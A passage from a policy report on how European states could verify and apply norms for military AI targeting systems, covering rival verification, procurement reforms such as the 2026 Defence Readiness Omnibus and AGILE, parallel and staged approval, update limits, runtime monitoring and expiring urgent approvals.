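This answer is decisive for existing duties but less so for new ones. A rule that officers must check the date of an image before a strike mostly spells out the existing duty to verify targets, so an enemy's behaviour is no reason to drop it. A fixed five-minute period goes beyond what humanitarian law requires, and legislators may reasonably consider how much it would disadvantage their forces against an enemy without such a rule.

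Küsters and Conradie's other answer, that avoiding errors has military value, depends on numbers they do not provide. Suppose an army plans to fire 100 missiles, 10 of them at the wrong targets. If a review catches half of these errors, the army can use five missiles against real targets instead. It benefits overall if the delay lets two launchers escape, but not if it lets ten escape.

Many of the proposed norms do not slow an army down in combat, because testers and lawyers do most of their work before a battle and software can write logs automatically. The argument about rivals is therefore strongest against review periods for targets that can move or shoot back, and it is a poor reason to reject the whole set of norms.

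### How rivals could check each other

Küsters and Conradie argue that if rivals cannot verify that Europe is keeping to its limits, its promise to do so is "cheap talk" in the game theory sense, because it gives them no reason to change their own behaviour. Nuclear treaties solved this problem with satellites, inspections and agreed rules for counting missiles. AI is harder to verify, because two systems with the same chips and the same code can behave very differently depending on their training.

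Verification does not have to be perfect. Küsters and Conradie cite the theory of repeated games, and a simple example shows how it works. Suppose a state gains an amount *g* in each year that it secretly breaks an agreement. If its rival finds out, the agreement collapses, and every later year is worse by an amount *l* than if both had kept it. The state gives next year a weight of *w* compared with this year, where *w* is between 0 and 1. Cheating does not pay if the yearly chance of detection, *d*, is high enough:

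d ≥ g(1 − w) ÷ (l × w)

If *g* and *l* are equal and *w* is 0.9, a detection rate of about 11 per cent a year is enough. If the state expects a war and *w* falls to 0.5, detection must be certain. This is why Küsters and Conradie warn that reputation may not restrain states in an acute conflict, when civilians most need protection.

They propose four methods of verification and acknowledge weaknesses in each.

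| Method | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published tests of how models behave in military crises | Whether a model escalates or respects limits | Developers could stage the results |
| Monitoring of computing power | Chip stocks, chip imports and the electricity use of data centres | It shows capacity, not behaviour, and smaller models need fewer chips |
| Reports of AI targeting errors | Whether a state admits errors and helps to find the cause | States have strong reasons to hide them |
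| A standard layer of limits in the software, with outside audits | Whether the limits are present and intact | A state could disable the layer after the audit |

Staged test results can make dishonest states look the same as honest ones. Suppose half of all states comply with an agreement and their models pass a published test 95 per cent of the time, while the other half stage their results well enough to pass 90 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the probability that a state complies from 50 to only 51 per cent. If inspectors kept the questions secret and only 20 per cent of the cheating states passed, a pass would raise it to 83 per cent.

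Monitoring chips is the most practical of the four today, because inspectors can count hardware and satellites can see data centres. But it would probably do little to constrain Russia. By Küsters and Conradie's own account, Russian forces rely on openly available civilian models from other countries, so they do not need chips to train their own.

The audited software layer would come closest to verifying compliance with the norms themselves. Küsters and Conradie imagine an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, perhaps with secure hardware in the chips to record whether anyone has changed the limits. They call this the most speculative option, and no international body yet has the experts to do the work.

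European states could try the inspection method on each other first. For instance, German inspectors could audit a French targeting system, then see whether French engineers could disable the system's limits without being caught. If the method failed between allies who wanted it to work, there would be little point in offering it to Russia or China.

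## How the norms could be applied without delaying useful systems

European governments are unlikely to accept norms that keep useful systems from their soldiers. Software that detects incoming drones can save lives, so delaying it can lead to deaths. The delay the norms would add depends on what already delays military AI and on how armies organise the new checks.

### What slows military AI in Europe

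Before the British defence ministry opened a three-month route for buying software and AI in April 2026, its contracts above £20 million took an average of six and a half years, according to CSIS. An AI model chosen at the start of such a purchase would be long out of date by the time the army received it.

The European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026) reports that member states' defence spending grew by about 79 per cent between 2020 and 2025, but warns that new money takes time to become military capability. The auditors point to poor coordination between EU and national funding, the lack of an effective common plan, and possible shortages of materials, components and skilled staff. Their main messages do not list legal or safety checks among the constraints, but this is only weak evidence that such checks cause little delay, because the auditors reviewed defence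 in general rather than AI.

EU grants have been slow too. Euronews (2026) reports that the European Defence Fund has disappointed people who wanted speed, and that critics call it too rigid for modern warfare. Research Professional News' *Precursor to €8 billion European Defence Fund suffered delays* describes similar criticism of the fund's predecessor by auditors.

The European Defence Fund required companies with owners outside the EU to provide security guarantees, and an evaluation of the fund found that these took too much time and paperwork. The Council of the EU's *Letter to the Chairs of the European Parliament's SEDE and ITRE Committees* (2026) cites this evaluation in the final compromise text for a new innovation programme. This legal check concerned who controlled a company, not how its products behaved.

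Small firms also struggle to get their products tested. The Romanian article *Ce este AGILE, programul UE de 115 milioane de euro*, published by Gândul, explains that a firm may have a working prototype but no access to firing ranges, laboratories, certification facilities or soldiers to try it. Even large organisations lack qualified staff, and the British officers responsible for AI all reported needing more.

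Data and models are further obstacles. The European Defence Agency devotes part of its TAID white paper to data frugality, the need to develop AI with little data. An army may have only a few photographs of a new enemy vehicle. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argues that European allies need to be able to use military AI without the United States, which dominates the AI industry. Training advanced models in Europe would take a lot of computing power.

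None of this evidence shows how long a European army spends on the legal review or safety testing of an AI system. The Council's text praises the speed of small Ukrainian suppliers but gives no figures for how long their products spend in testing or how many faults the tests miss. Armies could start measuring the time spent on review and testing by recording when each system enters and leaves each stage of approval.

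### The speed reforms of 2026

The Defence Readiness Omnibus is a package of three EU laws intended to speed up arms production. Parliament adopted it in September 2026, according to EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026). Its best-known change is a standard limit of 42 working days for permits. EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to strengthen Europe's defence readiness* explains that these permits are for projects such as building or expanding a factory. The limit does not apply to approving AI systems.

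Authorities can extend the 42 days twice, to a maximum of 102 working days, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus V* (2026). In The Brussels Times' *EU executive praises deal to slash defence industry red tape, speeding permits* (2026), EU defence commissioner Andrius Kubilius said the wait would fall from up to four years to at most 100 days. Because the limit counts working days, the longest wait is nearly five months.

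If the authority does not reply in time, the applicant may normally go ahead. Governments can make exceptions for projects that pose a grave risk to human health or national security. Armies should not apply the same default to AI that helps select targets. If the lawyers reviewing a system miss their deadline, it should stay out of service until they finish.

The Omnibus also simplifies purchasing. The EU's defence procurement rules will apply only to supply and service contracts worth at least €2 million, so an army can buy software below that value with fewer formalities. Governments do not have to report statistics on their defence purchases until the end of 2030, which may make it harder for outsiders to see what armies are buying.

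The Council's summary of the package does not mention AI. The changes to the European Defence Fund mostly concern grants, paperwork and access to results. BILL's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry* (2026), an automated legislative tracker, does not list the Fund's rule on autonomous weapons among the articles that the proposal would change.

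The new innovation programme, AGILE, includes an AI safeguard. The Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation* (2026) announced AGILE's formal adoption on 12 October, with €115 million for small and medium-sized firms. It runs for one year, 2027, and should produce equipment that armed forces can use within one to three years. The Brussels Times' *EU defence pact to fast-track €115m for disruptive small-scale innovation* reports a four-month target for awarding grants. Euronews lists AI for military decision-making among the technologies AGILE could fund.

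AGILE's final compromise text repeats the European Defence Fund's ban on lethal autonomous weapons that offer no possibility of meaningful human control. Like the Fund's ban, it does not cover software that only recommends targets. A recital adds that checking compliance "should not cause delays" in the programme. An official who could not tell within four months whether people could control a drone would be under pressure to accept the firm's description of it.

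The text protects the EU's money. The Commission may initially award a grant based on a firm's own declaration that it is eligible, but cannot pay until it has completed the full evaluation. The text also allows AGILE to pay for certification and provides for fast access to EU test facilities where possible, which could help firms meet safety requirements sooner.

But AGILE has no equivalent of the European Defence Fund's ethics screening. Its award criteria cover how disruptive the product is, the quality of the proposal, cost, speed of delivery and cybersecurity. They do not mention the risk to civilians. The Commission must evaluate the programme by July 2028. Its report must include the number of small firms and the uptake of their products, but need not cover errors or accidents. Neither reform requires an audit log, a published error rate or a minimum review period, and neither changes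 the duty to conduct a weapons review.

### Whether regulation deters military innovation

*The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe* (Greene, 2024) argues that the AI Act will affect armies despite its military exclusion, because advanced AI usually starts with commercial companies and reaches the military later. Greene's example is Palantir's platform for military customers, which builds on progress in civilian language models. Large AI companies can afford lawyers to interpret the Act, but small ones may not be able to, so Europe could have fewer civilian products for its armies to adapt.

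Greene plausibly explains how a civilian law could harm military innovation, but gives no data. The Act's main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, so compliance with them cannot yet have delayed a military project, though some firms may have held back in anticipation. A firm that works only for armed forces can avoid the Act altogether, which is partly why Greene suggests that governments involve companies in military research from the beginning.

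The argument about costs to small firms is stronger against new norms for military AI, because a firm could not avoid those norms by working only for the army. But it is a better reason to help small firms pay for testing and documentation than to impose no duties. AGILE can already cover up to 100 per cent of a project's eligible costs.

ICDS wants European allies to accelerate the "coherent and safe deployment" of military AI. It describes adoption across European NATO countries as uneven. Since most of these countries are subject to the same EU laws, the differences are probably due more to money, skills and national priorities than to EU regulation.

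ICDS also gives Europe a reason to do more of its own checking. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would follow principles the allies shared, but the second Trump administration has put speed ahead of many of those principles. European armies therefore cannot rely on American approval of a system as much as they once did, and an army without its own testers will lose time.

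### Running the checks side by side

An army can avoid much of the delay without dropping any check by running tasks in parallel. In a hypothetical case, a system that recommends targets needs 60 days of testing, 30 days of legal review, 20 days for a fundamental rights assessment and 25 days of operator training. If each task starts only when the previous one ends, the army waits 135 days. If the other three tasks take place during the testing and a ten-day final sign-off follows, it waits 70 days.

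| Task | One after another | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Days 1 to 60 | Days 1 to 60 |
| Legal review | Days 61 to 90 | Days 31 to 60 |
| Rights assessment | Days 91 to 110 | Days 1 to 20 |
| Training | Days 111 to 135 | Days 36 to 60 |
| Final sign-off | Included in each task | Days 61 to 70 |

The order of the steps still matters. The rights assessment comes first because it identifies the people the testers need to consider. The lawyers start on day 31, when they can see the first test results, and the operators train on nearly finished software. During the sign-off, the approving officer checks whether the final results still support what the lawyers assumed and the operators learned.

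Once the tasks overlap, abolishing the rights assessment would save no time, because testing would still take 60 days. The army would need most of that testing anyway to find out whether the software works. To speed up approval further, it would have to shorten the tests, and the easiest way to do that safely is to provide more testers and better facilities.

The main risk is that the lawyers will have to repeat their review, for example if the last tests show that the software often mistakes farm lorries for launchers in woodland. Another 30 days of legal review would bring the total to 100 days, still 35 fewer than doing everything in sequence. But it would take more time from qualified people, who are already scarce.

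A shortage of lawyers could also cancel the benefit. If five systems arrive on the same day and one legal team reviews them in turn from day 31, the last review ends on day 180 and that system enters service on day 190. Hiring a second team would bring that date forward to day 130, saving 60 days without removing a safeguard.

Even 135 days of checks would add only about 6 per cent to a purchase that takes six and a half years, but they would take 50 per cent longer than a purchase through Britain's three-month route. Organising the checks well therefore matters more as procurement gets faster. If they took 70 days, they could fit within the time needed to agree the contract.

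### Matching the duties to the risk

Many military AI systems do not need all these checks. The AI Act already imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, and armies could do the same. The table compares a tool that predicts when lorry engines will need repair with one that recommends targets.

| Duty | Engine maintenance tool | Target recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Compare its predictions with past repairs | Measure false alarms and missed targets in every intended condition |
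| Legal review | Confirm briefly that it has no role in attacks | Conduct a full weapons review |
| Rights assessment | A short form, unless it also monitors mechanics | A full assessment, including civilians near targets |
| Training | A short introduction | A course, followed by tests with hidden errors |
| Human oversight | A mechanic can ignore the advice | An officer has time to review each target and authority to refuse it |
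| Records | Ordinary maintenance records | A protected audit log |
| Updates | The maintenance unit approves them | Testers approve them within limits that the lawyers have accepted |

Matching the checks to each system's risk could save a lot of specialists' time. Suppose an army has 100 AI systems. Eighty are low-risk and need five days of specialists' time each, 15 need 40 days each, and five need the full set of checks, which takes 135 days per system. The total is 1,675 days. Giving every system the full set would take 13,500 days, most of them spent on systems that are unlikely to hurt anyone.

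A ministry or supplier might choose the wrong category, either by mistake or to avoid work. For example, a product described as "situational awareness" might display likely enemy vehicles on a map. If officers use the map to decide what to attack, the product is in effect a target recommender. Maintenance tools can also be dangerous, because a missed fault in a helicopter engine can kill the crew.

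The category should therefore depend on the worst harm an error could realistically cause, ignoring any safeguards. Someone outside the project should check the category, and the army should review it when connecting the system to new data or giving its output to a new user. For example, a programme that tracks fuel deliveries would need a higher category if analysts began using it to find enemy supply lines.

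### Shared test sites and shared evidence

Sharing test sites among European countries would spare small firms the search for a range and small armies the need to build one. AGILE makes a modest start by promising fast access to EU facilities. It also provides for access to facilities in associated countries, which could include Ukraine, if those countries agree. Ukrainian sites could offer recent experience of jamming and enemy camouflage that a laboratory in Brussels would lack. The Omnibus might help governments build new sites faster, because it offers quicker permits and lets each government decide which projects qualify.

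A shared site has its own weaknesses. Tests at a site in southern Spain would show little about how a system performs in snow-covered forests. Developers who return often may learn the test images and build software that passes the test but fails elsewhere. The site should therefore keep some images secret and replace them regularly. Firms will also want assurance that competitors cannot see their models.

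Countries could save more time by sharing test results. Suppose the 60 days of testing cover four conditions, with 15 days for each. The Dutch army has already tested the same version of the software in three of them, so Finland needs to test it only in snow-covered forest, which takes 15 days. Finland's legal review then becomes the longest task, and the whole process, including the sign-off, takes 40 days instead of 70.

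Finland would still have to make its own legal decision, as every state must when it acquires a weapon. It could accept Dutch evidence about the software's error rate without accepting Dutch conclusions about how to use it, but the two armies would need to define "false alarm" in the same way. An earlier auditors' review, reported by EUbusiness, found that European forces already have trouble working together because they lack common technical standards.

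The greatest danger of shared evidence is that a mistake in one country's tests spreads to every country that relies on them. Finland could guard against this by repeating 30 of the Dutch trials. It would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one error if the true error rate were 10 per cent, but only a 45 per cent chance if the rate were 2 per cent. A spot check can reveal a badly flawed test, but Finland would need far more trials to confirm a low error rate.

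### Approval in stages

An army can run a system that is not yet ready for every use in the background, where it makes recommendations that nobody acts on, and compare these with what officers find by their usual methods. This delays nothing, since the officers continue to work as before. The comparison will not reveal errors that both the software and the officers make.

The army can then approve the conditions it has finished testing. If it tests open country first, by day and by night, it has those results after 30 days. If the other checks run at the same time and sign-off takes ten days, soldiers could use the software in open country from day 40 and in woodland and snow from day 70. Each approval would apply only to the conditions named in it.

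The European Defence Agency's sequence runs from simulation to field trials, feedback, and then final validation for deployment. Approval in stages would instead allow limited use before the last tests are complete. This suits systems whose limits a unit can enforce, such as a radar tool used at one air base. It is less suitable for a drone approved only for open country, because the wind or an enemy could force it into woodland.

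Commanders will also want to ignore the limits once they have a useful tool. The army should set the requirements for each stage in advance, for example a maximum false-alarm rate, so that nobody can relax them to fit the results. If the evidence for the next stage is missing, the system should remain at the current one.

### Limits for updates, agreed in advance

Frequent updates are harder to manage because military software may need to change overnight, as in the example of the camouflaged missile batteries. The European Defence Agency recommends incremental change management, which means approving a series of small changes without repeating the whole development process. It argues that highly automated development tools make rapid updates possible.

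One way to avoid delays is to approve a range of future changes together with the original system. Under a similar rule in the AI Act, civilian high-risk systems that continue to learn do not need a new conformity assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented in the first one.

For the missile batteries, the air force might allow engineers to add new images of the same kinds of target, taken with the same cameras. They could not add a new kind of target or let the software act without confirmation. Every new version would have to pass the old tests and stay below a fixed false-alarm rate. An engineer who had not built the update would check the results in the morning, and before takeoff pilots would learn what had changed.

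The limits must be measured against the version that the army originally approved. If each update were allowed to raise the false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points above the previous version's, 20 updates could raise it from 1 per cent to 3 per cent without any update breaking the rule. Among 10,000 civilian vehicles, that would mean 300 false alarms instead of 100.

Even a fixed limit covers only the errors that testers thought to measure, and passing the earlier tests will show mainly that the model has not become worse at its earlier task.

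### Monitoring during use

The European Defence Agency recommends a managed transition towards more runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates and restricting it when something looks wrong. This approach is attractive for military AI because testers cannot foresee everything an enemy will do.

A simple monitor might compare each image with the conditions in which the software was tested. If the image is too dark or shows unfamiliar terrain, the monitor withholds the software's recommendation and sends the image to a person to examine. It could also raise an alarm if the software suddenly flags far more vehicles than usual.

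Suppose the software examines images of 1,000 vehicles, 900 on open roads and 100 in woodland. It is wrong about 0.5 per cent of the vehicles on the roads and 20 per cent of those in woodland, which makes about 25 errors. A monitor correctly withholds 80 of the woodland images and wrongly withholds 45 of the road images. The remaining recommendations contain about eight errors, but people have to examine the 125 withheld images themselves.

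A monitor like this could make an early, limited approval safer, because it would help keep the software within its tested conditions. But the army would have to test the monitor too. An enemy might learn to trigger it, for example with smoke, and leave the unit without its software at a critical moment. The unit therefore has to be able to work without the software.

Monitoring can also miss problems that nobody anticipated. A monitor that checked only images would not have flagged the old database record behind the Minab strike. Another monitor could have compared the record's age with recent images, but only if someone had thought of that problem beforehand. A monitor that relies on what soldiers find after an attack detects errors too late to protect the people who were there. Runtime assurance can replace some repeated testing of rare conditions, but not the basic tests or the legal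 review.

### Urgent approvals that expire

Even 40 days can be too long. If an enemy introduces a new type of drone that existing defences do not recognise, soldiers will want updated detection software within days. A senior officer could grant an urgent approval that lists the checks not yet completed, limits the software to detecting and intercepting those drones, and expires on a fixed date.

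Suppose the officer grants urgent approval on day 10 for 30 days, renewable once. If renewed, it ends on day 70, when the normal process should finish. The software enters service 60 days sooner, while the testers and lawyers continue their work. If they find a serious fault, the officer withdraws the approval at once.

Some checks should come before deployment even in an emergency. Article 36 has no exception for urgent weapons, though lawyers can review one narrow use much faster than general use. The army also needs a basic test of whether the software confuses the new drone with friendly or civilian aircraft, and a working log from the first day.

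Temporary measures tend to last. The European Court of Auditors notes that some EU defence programmes began as emergency responses to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and later became long-term programmes. That may have been sensible for funding, but a targeting system should not become permanent without being tested. Renewal should require a more senior officer's approval and proof that the missing work has progressed. After the final date, the unit should return to the previous version. It should be warned well in advance so that it does not lose the software during an operation.

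### Rules that come too early or too late

All these methods depend on legislators knowing what to require. The British scholar David Collingridge explained why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

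The AI Act shows that a rule written early can prove inadequate. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. A law that set a five-minute review for every AI-recommended target could also prove inadequate, because some targets need much more time than others.

Waiting for a new EU regulation on military AI products is also risky, because it would probably take three or four years. AGILE will award its grants in 2027 for products that armies can use within one to three years, so most should be ready between 2028 and 2030. Many of the systems the regulation was meant to shape could already be in service before it is in place.

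The best approach is to decide early on features that are expensive to add later, and to leave open the numbers that are easy to change. Suppose an army orders 2,000 drones. An audit log costs €1,000 per drone (€2 million in total) if it is included in the design, and €5,000 per drone (€10 million in total) if it is added afterwards. On cost alone, the army should include the log from the start if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that it will need one. The case is stronger in practice, because a log added later would not cover events before it was installed.

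The same reasoning applies to access for testers, a record of every software version and the ability to switch off individual functions. The length of a review period, by contrast, may be only a software setting. Legislators could require the setting now, start with a provisional value for each kind of target, and require armies to revise those values as results from exercises come in.

A review date helps only if somebody collects the evidence in time. The Commission's 2028 report on AGILE would be an early opportunity to do so. The Commission could ask firms that receive grants how long each check took, what faults it found and whether those faults would have mattered in combat. Governments could then drop checks that find nothing and assign more people to those that find faults.
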